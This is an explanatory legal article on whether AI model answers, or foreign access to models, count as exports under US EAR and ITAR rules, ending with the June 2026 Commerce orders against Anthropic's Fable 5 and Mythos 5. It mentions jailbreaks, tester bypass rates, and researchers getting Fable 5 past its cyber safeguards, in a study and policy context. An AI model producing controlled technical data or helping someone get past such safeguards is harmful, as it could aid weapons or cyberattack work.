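# When a model's answer counts as an export of controlled technology

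## How US export rules treat information

Export controls are government restrictions on what people and companies may send to other countries. The United States uses them to keep weapons, and goods that help to make weapons, away from adversaries. The controls cover information as well as objects. A manufacturer that needs a licence to ship a listed machine abroad may need another to email the machine's drawings to the buyer. Under US law, an engineer who explains those drawings to a foreign colleague may have exported them to the colleague's home country, even if both people are in the United States.

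Officials wrote these rules with blueprints, manuals and conversations in mind. The rules fit AI models awkwardly because a model can write an engineering explanation for a user in any country without anyone on the sending side reading it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a "policy vacuum" in which neither responsible agency has issued authoritative guidance on such answers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nonetheless ordered the developer Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models, on legal grounds that lawyers dispute. Whether an answer, or access to the model behind it, counts as an export depends first on a few definitions in two sets of federal regulations.

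### Two statutes and two lists

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to govern dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military, terrorist, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the core of the EAR is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* divides the list into ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems. Each category has separate groups for hardware, materials, software and technology, so the know-how for a machine is listed separately from the machine itself. An American item that no entry describes is still subject to the EAR's rules on end users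 and end uses, which can require a licence because of who will receive the item or what they will do with it.

Weapons come under an older statute, the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) under that act. Under Part 120 of the ITAR, the State Department decides what goes on the US Munitions List, with the Defense Department's agreement (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 120.55 Access Information*, 2022). A buyer's peaceful purpose does not by itself exempt an article from control. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a rule that took effect that September, rearranged the definitions, so older guides cite outdated section numbers. The definition of "export", for instance, moved from 120.17 to 120.50.

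Commerce controls some military items as well as civil ones. The "600 series" of its Commerce Control List covers munitions, including some that used to be on the Munitions List. Commerce generally controls unclassified production know-how for a 600-series aircraft part, even if the part will go into an aircraft that State controls. Anyone in doubt can ask State for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, a formal ruling on which list applies. Treasury's sanctions can also apply, depending on who the other party is. The Atomic Energy Act has its own prohibitions on sharing nuclear-weapons information.

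| | Commerce Department | State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Export Control Reform Act | Arms Export Control Act |
| Office | BIS | DDTC |
| Regulations | EAR (title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or CFR, parts 730 to 774) | ITAR (22 CFR parts 120 to 130) |
| List | Commerce Control List | US Munitions List |
| Term for controlled information | "technology" | "technical data" |
| Term for the public-information exclusion | "published" | "public domain" |

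### Which information the two regimes cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples include blueprints, formulae, tables, computer-aided design files, spoken communications and whatever a person can learn by looking. The service manual for an industrial laser is therefore technology, and so is what a technician says on the phone about a fault in it. A note adds that modifying an existing design creates a new item with its own technology. If an engineer alters a public design, the fact that the original was public does not settle whether the technology for the new item is controlled.

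Almost any useful fact about a machine would meet that definition, but most such facts are not controlled. The rule linking the definition to the list, reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, covers only technology "required" for the development, production or use of listed items. BIS defines "required" narrowly, as the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance. In its example, a product is controlled if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Production technologies A, B and C allow a manufacturer to reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E allows it to reach 400. Only D and E are therefore "required" technology, even though the factory uses all five.

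The test is much looser when a list entry contains no number. The EAR's entry for military aircraft covers aircraft specially designed for a military use, and BIS treats any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" as required, "regardless of significance". How much of an engineering explanation the EAR controls can therefore depend on whether the relevant entry uses a numerical threshold or a description.

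The ITAR's counterpart is "technical data". The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, from the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations, gives the term four parts:

- information, other than software, required to design, develop, make, assemble, test, operate, maintain, repair or modify a defence article;
- classified information about items on the Munitions List or in the 600 series;
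- information under an invention secrecy order;
- software directly related to defence articles.

A repair procedure for a fighter's landing gear is a typical example of technical data. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, as well as basic marketing information and general system descriptions. A lecture on why wings produce lift and a brochure describing the fighter's role are therefore not technical data.

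The definition of technical data also uses the word "required", but State did not define the word when it revised part 120. Exporters of technical data have no equivalent of the EAR's 400 MHz example and must rely on the word's ordinary meaning. This makes the outer limit of technical data harder to determine than that of controlled EAR technology, so the exclusions matter more.

The ITAR also controls assistance itself. A "defence service" includes assisting or training foreign persons in the design, manufacture, repair or use of a defence article, and performing one for a foreign person counts as an export. The definition of technical data excludes public-domain information, but the text of the clause on assistance has no such exclusion, so one could argue that an adviser who works entirely from library books still performs a controlled service.

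### Export and release

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* first defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, and section 120.50 of the ITAR opens in nearly the same words. Emailing a listed drawing from Ohio to a supplier in Munich is an export, and so is carrying it there on a laptop. The ITAR adds some less obvious cases, such as handing a defence article to a foreign embassy in Washington.

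Under section 120.54 of the ITAR, sending or storing unclassified technical data with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export if no third party has the means to decrypt it and the data stays out of Russia and a list of proscribed countries. The intended recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or somebody with permission to receive the data, so the exception does not cover the Ohio engineer whose Munich supplier has no authorisation.

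When nothing crosses a border, the legal test for an export is whether information was "released". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* lists two main forms: a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing. Section 120.56 of the ITAR applies the same two forms to technical data. Both sets of rules also require authorisation to use a password or decryption key to give a foreign person access to controlled information.

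Whether a laboratory tour releases technology depends on what it reveals. A visiting foreign scientist who walks past a listed furnace and sees a steel cabinet has learned nothing about how to build or run one. If the guide opens the control screen and goes through the settings that give the furnace its listed performance, the guide has released technology, by both inspection and conversation. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, counts reading plans as a release, and also hands-on training if it involves "use" technology for controlled equipment. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, a foreign person in the United States may operate an EAR-controlled item without an export licence, but may need one to receive the technology or source code behind it. Much of the argument over foreign users of AI models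 is about whether they are only operating an item or also receiving the technology or source code behind it.

### Deemed exports and the question of nationality

The law treats a release to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* describes the EAR version as the sharing or release of controlled technology or source code. The EAR's deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer executes.

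A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and companies that are neither incorporated nor organised to do business in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* lists tourists, students, researchers, airline personnel and diplomats as examples. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* lists the usual applicants for deemed export licences as universities, high-technology research institutions, biochemical firms, and the medical and computer sectors. These organisations know whom they are employing or hosting and can check a person's passport before giving them access to a file.

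The EAR and the ITAR differ on which of a person's citizenships matter. An engineer might have given up Chinese citizenship twenty years ago to become a Canadian, and now work in Texas on a temporary visa. Under the EAR, a release to her is an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which is Canada. Under the ITAR, it is an export to every country in which she "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency", which includes both China and Canada. BIS's guidance page refers loosely to a person's "country or countries of nationality", but section 734.13 of the EAR specifies only the most recent one. A company that knows only its user's current nationality may therefore be able to apply the EAR but not the ITAR.

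The ITAR and the EAR also differ in when they require a licence. Under the eCFR text on ITAR disclosures, a US person needs a licence to disclose technical data to a foreign person orally, visually or in documents, unless an exemption applies. Under the EAR, the need for a licence depends on the item and the country. Just Security gives the example of the same transfer to three recipients. A transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, one to a South African in the United States may trigger the deemed-export rule, and one to a Russian in Russia may be illegal.

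### Information that is already public

Both regimes exclude information already available to the public, though on different terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats whether the EAR apply as the first step in working out anyone's obligations. Published technology is excluded at that step because it is not "subject to the EAR."

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples are subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, public websites, and manuscripts submitted to a journal in the hope of publication. The words "such as" introduce the list, so other routes can qualify. A machinist publishes a tutorial by posting it on an open website, but not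 by sending it to twelve customers under a confidentiality agreement.

BIS keeps two kinds of published material subject to the EAR. The first is some encryption software. The second is files on the internet that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce certain firearms, or their frames or receivers. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* also lists exclusions from the EAR that do not depend on publication in this sense, including fundamental research, instruction in catalogue courses, patents and non-proprietary system descriptions.

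The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion is narrower than the EAR's exclusion for published information. Section 120.34 covers information that "is published and which is generally accessible or available to the public" through one of eight channels. Seven are bookstores and newsstands, open subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patent offices, open conferences in the United States, and fundamental research at accredited American universities. The eighth and broadest is public release "in any form", which applies only after the responsible government department or agency approves it. The list does not mention websites. Posting a document on the open internet removes most technology from EAR control, but it does not clearly remove technical data from ITAR control. A large part of what AI models learn from comes from the open internet.

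### Four things a model's developer could export

A company that trains and runs an AI model has several things that might leave the country or reach a foreign person. People arguing about "exporting AI" misunderstand each other when one side means the model and the other means its replies.

The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, let anyone with enough computing power run the model. Copying them from California to a server in Frankfurt is plainly a transmission out of the United States. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving a person access to the weights is probably a release of technology. It cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls them "the actual technology item itself". The weights fit less easily under the EAR's definition of a program as a sequence of instructions, since a file of learned numbers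 is not obviously one. Whether the Frankfurt transfer needs a licence is a separate question. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a classification for model weights, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025.

Source code is the human-readable program engineers write to train or run the model. The EAR's deemed-export rule explicitly covers it. If a developer in Seattle gives a colleague on a work visa access to a repository of controlled source code, that is a release. Giving the same colleague only the compiled program is not a release, but sending that program abroad would still be an export of software.

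When someone uses a model over a network, they type a prompt, a server runs the model, and text comes back. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. If access is an export, the thing exported must be something other than a copy of the model, such as its capabilities or the use of it.

By contrast, a single answer plainly reaches the user, and its content is what matters. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary need not obtain a model's weights to benefit from it, since a web interface may be enough to draw out controlled information. Most replies contain nothing on either list. A French user might receive two thousand answers about recipes, tax forms and Python, and one that sets out the required technology for a listed machine tool. On one view, the company exported something when it opened her account, and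 on another, only when it sent that one reply.

Five questions decide whether any of these transfers needs permission, and who must obtain it.

1. Is the information listed? Classification is slow work even for specialists, who may spend hours comparing technical details with the regulatory text. A negative answer usually ends the inquiry, unless an end-use or end-user rule applies.
2. Is it excluded as public? The regime has to be settled first, because the same web page can satisfy the EAR's test and fail the ITAR's.
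3. Was it released to a foreign person? Transmission abroad counts as an export without any separate finding of release. Within the United States, something must actually reveal the information.
4. Does that destination need a licence? For a deemed export the destination is a nationality, and users of an online service can misstate both where they are and who they are.
5. Who is responsible? The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The ITAR uses the word without defining it. When an engineer emails a drawing, the exporter is the engineer or the employer. When a model writes the drawing at a stranger's request, no employee chose to send it, and the candidates are the company that trained the model, the company that deployed it and the user who asked.

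## The view that an answer is an export when its content is controlled

If an engineer in Munich asks an American model how to make a listed part and the model returns a working method, the method has reached Munich, just as it would have if a colleague in Ohio had emailed it. The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, argues that US law treats the two cases alike. On whether export controls can apply to a model's answers, the Institute wrote in Just Security, "The clear answer under existing law is yes." Joe Khawam, who directs the Institute's AI policy work, spent more than a decade as a State Department lawyer, according to his contributor profile at Just Security.

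The argument starts from both regimes' definitions, which identify controlled information by whether it helps somebody design, make, operate or repair a listed item. Neither definition mentions an author, so the legal test is the same whether an engineer wrote the information, a clerk photocopied it from a blueprint, or a model generated it. The Institute also argues on policy grounds that a schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document, because a reader can build the same thing from either. An exemption for machine-written text would also invite evasion, since a company could have a model paraphrase a controlled manual and send the paraphrase abroad.

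A release is easy to show under the content argument, because the answer itself reaches the user. Even the Harvard Law Review essay, which doubts that access is an export, says that each answer is "obviously released to a user".

The argument is easiest to make when a model repeats something it has memorised. Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) points out that a model's training data may include controlled documents, and that researchers have got models to output such data directly. If a model recites a page of a confidential engine manual to a foreign user, the user receives the same content as if someone had sent them the page. The argument is harder to make when the training data contained nothing controlled. The paper says that such a model could still, at least in theory, combine several overviews, each too general to count as technology,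 into an answer detailed enough to qualify. Whether public facts remain public once combined is a separate dispute.

An answer must also be "subject to the EAR", which is easy to show when an American company generates it on a server in Virginia. If a company runs a model entirely outside the United States, on foreign servers and with no controlled American training data, its answers may fall outside the regulations. Mixed cases are harder. Under the EAR's de minimis rule, foreign technology becomes subject to American control when American technology makes up a large enough share of its value. To apply that rule to an answer, someone would have to identify which training data produced it and what each part was worth, and Steptoe doubts that anyone can.

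In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein analyses the June 2026 order against Anthropic and makes a more guarded version of the content argument. He asks whether the government meant to control the model's weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, or any use of the running model. On dangerous content, he notes that the EAR define technology as "information necessary" for developing or using items that the EAR otherwise cover, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. He writes that this wording "arguably sweeps in outputs from AI models." His claim is narrower than the Institute's because it concerns only the EAR and specific categories of dangerous answer. He does not think that it justifies a ban on all foreign use by itself. The government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters fail to stop the dangerous answers, which the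 company disputes.

The Harvard essay accepts much of this but argues that it does not describe what Commerce did. The June letter imposed a licence requirement on two named models. It mentioned no individual answers and identified no controlled items that the models could help make. BIS has also said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and an answer that nobody has yet requested exists only potentially. On this reading, the content argument could make a company liable for an answer it has already delivered, but it only weakly supports an order that stops all answers in advance.

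### What the Law Reform Institute's test found

This view matters little in practice unless models can produce controlled information, so the Law Reform Institute tested publicly available models from four leading US developers. The testers asked each model about several categories of defence articles on the US Munitions List. An ITAR expert who had previously analysed commodity jurisdiction questions for the State Department's DDTC then assessed whether the answers would probably qualify as technical data. The expert judged that every model gave answers that probably would in at least one category.

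The testers asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. A determined adversary would probably have obtained more. The Institute cites research in which professional testers got past models' defences more than 70 percent of the time.

In other respects, the result is weaker than it sounds. The model may have failed in every category but one, since the Institute says only "at least one category" and gives no rates. The Institute also keeps the categories secret to avoid showing readers how to get around the ITAR. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test or disputing the expert's classifications. The expert judged what would "likely" qualify, and only the State Department can make a formal determination.

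The Institute did not manufacture anything to check whether the models' instructions were accurate. It presents this as a practical limit, but accuracy may also matter legally. The ITAR cover information "required" to make a defence article, and instructions that don't work are arguably not required to make anything. An ITAR specialist reading a plausible answer can tell that it has the form and detail of technical data, but may not be able to tell whether the instructions work.

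The article appeared before Anthropic released the models that Commerce restricted in June 2026, so the test probably understates what current systems can do. Developers' own biological evaluations also suggest this. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models frequently exceeded human experts in biology. But company evaluators test whether a model could help an attacker. They do not sort its answers by entry on a control list, and a model can outperform experts on an examination using only material found in textbooks.

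Developers have nevertheless begun to treat controlled answers as a practical problem, at least in their own laboratories. Many of the best biosecurity specialists are Canadian, British or European. If a model describes how to produce a listed toxin during a test in San Francisco, and an employee shows the answer to a Canadian colleague, the employee may have made a deemed export. Bloomfield and colleagues report that government authorisation can take a month or more, while companies try to finish evaluations in weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. OpenAI would have little reason to ask for this unless some of the material such tests generate is controlled.

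The same issue arises when a company's staff use its models in their ordinary work. They often work with models that are more capable and have fewer safeguards than the public versions, and many of these employees are foreign nationals. The Institute recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, a company logs its employees' conversations with the model, screens the people who have access, trains them in the rules and audits the results. A public service with millions of strangers as users has no comparable arrangement.

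### A question about a turbine blade

The Commerce Control List includes know-how for some components of a jet engine's hot section, the part through which the burning gas passes. Suppose the list includes one type of blade because it withstands more heat and load than a stated figure, and a user asks an American model how manufacturers make such blades.

One possible answer explains the general principles. The gas is hotter than the metal can withstand, so manufacturers cool the blade from inside, coat it, and control how the alloy solidifies. An introductory engineering textbook would cover all of this.

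In the other possible exchange, the user describes a series of failed castings, and the model proposes new process settings that do not appear in any publication. The settings work, and the user's foundry can use them to make blades that exceed the listed figure.

The general principles are not listed, because they apply to uncontrolled blades as much as to the listed one and so are not "required" technology under the EAR. Some of the new settings are listed, because they take the blade past the controlled figure.

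The general principles are in libraries and are uncontrolled anyway, but the new settings are not excluded as public, because nobody has published them. The model's reply does not publish them either. As the Institute argues, publication means general availability, and a reply to one prompt goes to one recipient. The EAR also exclude instruction in catalogue courses, so a professor could release the same settings to foreign students in such a course, but that exclusion does not cover a conversation with a model.

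The user's identity decides whether the content was released to a foreign person and whether the destination requires a licence. An exporter looks up the item's reasons for control in the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* and checks most of them against the country chart, which has a row for each country. For hot-section technology, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.14 Significant items* also requires a licence for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

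| User who receives the new settings | Export under the EAR? | Licence needed under the hot-section rule? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | No |
| Canadian citizen in Canada | Yes, by transmission to Canada | No |
| Brazilian student in Texas | Yes, a deemed export to Brazil | Yes |
| Anonymous user | Depends on who and where the user is | Unknown |

The citizen in Ohio receives no export because nothing leaves the country and no foreign person sees the settings. If she asks the same question on a trip to Mexico City, the answer crosses the border into a country that is not one of the three exempt ones. The Canadian receives an export that needs no licence under the hot-section rule, although a licence may still be necessary if the company knows of a forbidden use, such as a missile programme. The answer to the student in Texas needs a licence, even though she is closer to the server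 than the Canadian is. A British classmate could read the same answer without one.

The company cannot complete the analysis for an anonymous user, who may have misstated both name and location. To avoid all risk, it would have to treat the answer as though it were going to the most restricted destination, and would then also withhold it from a U.S. citizen in Ohio who had not proved who she was.

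The results change again if the blade belongs to a military engine. Commerce controls some of these engines. *Classification Details* is a third-party copy of the relevant entry, which covers technology "required" for developing, producing or overhauling military gas turbine engines and related goods. Other military engines are on the State Department's Munitions List. For those, both the Canadian and the Brazilian would need authorisation unless an exemption applied, and the ITAR have few. The general principles would still be uncontrolled under either regime.

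### The "required" threshold

The turbine example is deliberately clear-cut, but most technical answers fall somewhere between its two replies. For those answers, the word "required" substantially limits the content argument.

Rozenshtein relies on the phrase "information necessary", which comes from the EAR's general definition of technology, but the controls cover only the "required" part of that information. Information can be necessary for making a listed blade without being peculiarly responsible for the characteristics that get it listed. The foundry needs to know how to calibrate a furnace, inspect a casting for cracks and keep records for every blade it makes, not just the listed one.

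The same reasoning would exclude a great deal from Rozenshtein's version. A model that explains how computer memory works gives an attacker information necessary for writing an intrusion tool, but it gives every first-year programmer the same information, and none of that information is peculiar to the tool.

Suppose the model's answer to the foundry contains a dozen settings. If ten are normal practice for unlisted blades and two take the blade's performance past the listed figure, only those two are "required". A company could remove those two and send the rest, but to identify them it would have to know the listed figure, the performance that normal practice achieves, and the effect of each setting. For an untested process, even a specialist might have to run trials in a furnace to learn those effects.

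In its proposal for *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed "peculiarly responsible" among the terms it meant to define. The 2016 final rule revised the definition of "required" but left "peculiarly responsible" without a separate definition. Exporters must therefore reason by analogy from the worked example about a product's operating speed. That example involves five separate production methods, whereas the decisive detail in a page of a model's advice may be half a sentence, so there is plenty of room for disagreement about how the example applies.

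The threshold does not always help the company. Technology required for a listed item remains controlled when somebody applies it to a lesser product, so a user who asks only about a power-station turbine can still receive a controlled answer. The threshold also gives little protection where an entry sets no performance figure, as with military aircraft. A modest tip about a bracket that fits only a fighter's engine could be controlled, even though a long, sophisticated tutorial on metallurgy would not be.

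Specialised models are more likely than general ones to give answers that count as exports. Steptoe notes that some companies build models for a particular industry to generate controlled content. An engine maker might train a model on its own confidential blade designs so that its engineers can question it. The model would then routinely give answers above the threshold, and the company would need to know the nationality of every employee who used it. The company might also export the designs before the model answered anything, if it sent them overseas for labelling, in which workers mark up examples for a model to learn from.

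The content argument is strong in principle. If a model gives a foreign user the two settings that push a blade past the listed figure, it is hard to find anything in the definitions that exempts those settings because a machine wrote them. The argument is much weaker as a claim about technical answers in general, because most engineering help is common knowledge applied with care, and the EAR do not control most common knowledge. The Institute's test does not show how often ordinary models cross the EAR's threshold, because the expert applied the ITAR.

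### Help as a service

Consultants also sell the careful application of common knowledge, and both regimes have rules about help that apply whether or not any single fact is controlled. The Institute warns that capable models will give adversaries an on-demand technical consultant that can revise designs and troubleshoot problems. A foreign engineer with a cracked military turbine blade might exchange fifty messages with a model. Each reply could be textbook metallurgy, and by the end the engineer could know why the blade cracked and how to prevent it. A lawyer who checked the replies one at a time for technical data might find none.

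She would then have to consider whether the exchange was a defence service under the ITAR, which depends on whether someone furnished assistance to a foreign person. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that an American who used an AI system to help a foreign person develop a better weapon without authorisation would break the law even if the AI technology were uncontrolled. In CSET's example a person gives the help and uses the model as a tool, whereas the foreign engineer with the cracked blade dealt only with the model.

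A model is not a legal person, so it cannot furnish anything itself, but a company can. One may argue that a company that sells a model's answers furnishes whatever assistance they contain, just as it would if it employed people to write them. The company chose to offer the service, runs the servers, and may charge by the word. On the other hand, a company that sells engineering software also lets foreign customers solve problems, and few people would say that it is training them each time the program calculates a stress. The comparison is imperfect because a model also interprets the customer's problem and selects the advice, which used to require an adviser. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, written for defence contractors, treats what counts as technical data or a defence service as an open question for algorithms, training data, model weights and joint engineering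 work.

The argument that a company has provided a defence service is much easier to make when its employees take part. If an American company sends engineers to adapt its model for a foreign missile manufacturer, the engineers are assisting the manufacturer in the ordinary sense of the word, regardless of what the model later writes.

The EAR contain a similar rule that covers fewer subjects but a wider area. Section 744.6 forbids "US persons" anywhere in the world to support the development, production or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles without a licence. In October 2022 BIS used the section to restrict Americans' support for advanced chip manufacturing in China. That December Congress allowed BIS to extend such controls to support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. CSET explains that the rule applies even when all the technology involved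 is foreign, open source or published, because it controls the American's activity and not the information. A company that helped a weapons programme using only library books could therefore violate section 744.6 without exporting any controlled technology.

"US persons" here include companies organised under American law, their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. So the Brazilian student in Texas, who is a foreign person when she receives the turbine settings, counts as a US person if she helps someone else build a missile.

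Section 744.6 is limited mainly by its knowledge requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the rule as covering services that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. A company that answers millions of questions a day does not know, in the everyday sense, what most of its users are doing, but the EAR defines knowledge more broadly. The definition includes awareness of a "high probability", and a company that deliberately avoids learning the facts counts as knowing them. BIS also expects exporters to resolve suspicious signs, or "red flags", before they proceed. If a company's monitoring software marks a conversation as probable missile work and the company keeps answering, it will struggle to claim that it did not know. A company that switched the software off to avoid seeing warnings might struggle as well.

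The same breadth worries people who test models for safety. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an American researcher who gets a model to describe steps towards modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon, so that the developer can block such answers. They think the researcher has not assisted a weapons programme, and the rule's purpose supports that view. They want BIS to confirm this in writing, because a researcher who is wrong about the rule could go to prison.

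BIS can require a licence without proving what a company knew. Under the same section, it can inform a US person that an activity "could involve" a forbidden end use, and the person then needs a licence to continue.

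## The view that giving foreigners access to a capable model is an export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a notice of this kind, under a different section of the EAR, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed letter" because BIS uses it to inform one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter relied on a broader theory than the content argument. Under this theory, a company exports a capable model when it lets a foreign person use it, whatever that person asks.

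### The three letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Within days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to help find software flaws.

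Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. Its main sentence, quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not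 restrict.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that companies and public bodies in allied countries had no notice of the shutdown and no remedy under their contracts. Cybersecurity executives wrote to Lutnick that weekend, asking the government to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued.

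Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

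The third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane lists the three commitments that Anthropic made in return:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

The exact terms are not public, but Anthropic published a fuller list of its commitments. It promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant bypasses, and computing power for government testing. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 returned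 to users worldwide on 1 July.

Commerce can restore the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter defines no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### How BIS normally uses is-informed letters

BIS does not publish these letters, and until June it had mostly sent them to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the usual pattern. BIS tells an exporter that it needs a licence to deal with particular customers, often in China, whose work may involve weapons of mass destruction. A public rule covering the same customers often follows.

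The letters that Nvidia and AMD received in April 2025 were already wider than that. Miller & Chevalier (2025), another law firm, explains that they restricted certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H20, for China, Hong Kong, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, and for companies with headquarters there. Even so, Nvidia could tell from its letter which products and customers were covered, and it could go on selling the H20 in Canada. The Anthropic letter covered two products and every customer in the world who was not a US person.

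BIS can issue a letter quickly because it can skip the steps that slow its other decisions. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that is-informed letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. A company that receives a letter therefore has to apply for a licence through a process with more outside scrutiny than the letter itself received.

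### The two authorities Lutnick cited

The first was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. It allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

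The word "interim" helps Commerce, because it suggests that a control can come before a full rulemaking. It is less clear that Commerce may decide alone, and in private, which technologies are emerging. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they believe section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler's later answer to the committee was about is-informed letters in general. Even if he is right about those, Commerce may still have had to identify the models as emerging technology through that process first.

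The second authority was section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns "military-intelligence" uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to such a user, directly or by diversion. Reuters reported that officials feared this. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of such a risk some factual basis.

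The letter's restriction is broader than the rule it cites. Section 744.22 identifies the danger by country and end user, but the letter restricted foreigners equally, whatever their country or occupation. Harvard Law Review calls the citation odd and adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

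Commerce's best reply is the risk of diversion. Someone who opens an account in Toronto may be passing the answers to Moscow, and if the company cannot tell, every foreign account carries some risk. This argument is reasonable for anonymous customers, but it does not explain why the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose names and passports the company already had on file. Lutnick's second letter weakens the argument further. He wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", then exempted the foreign employees of more than 100 institutions without distinguishing between a British employee and a Chinese one. Commerce was by then judging risk by employer, which is sensible, but neither section 744.22 nor the deemed-export rule works that way.

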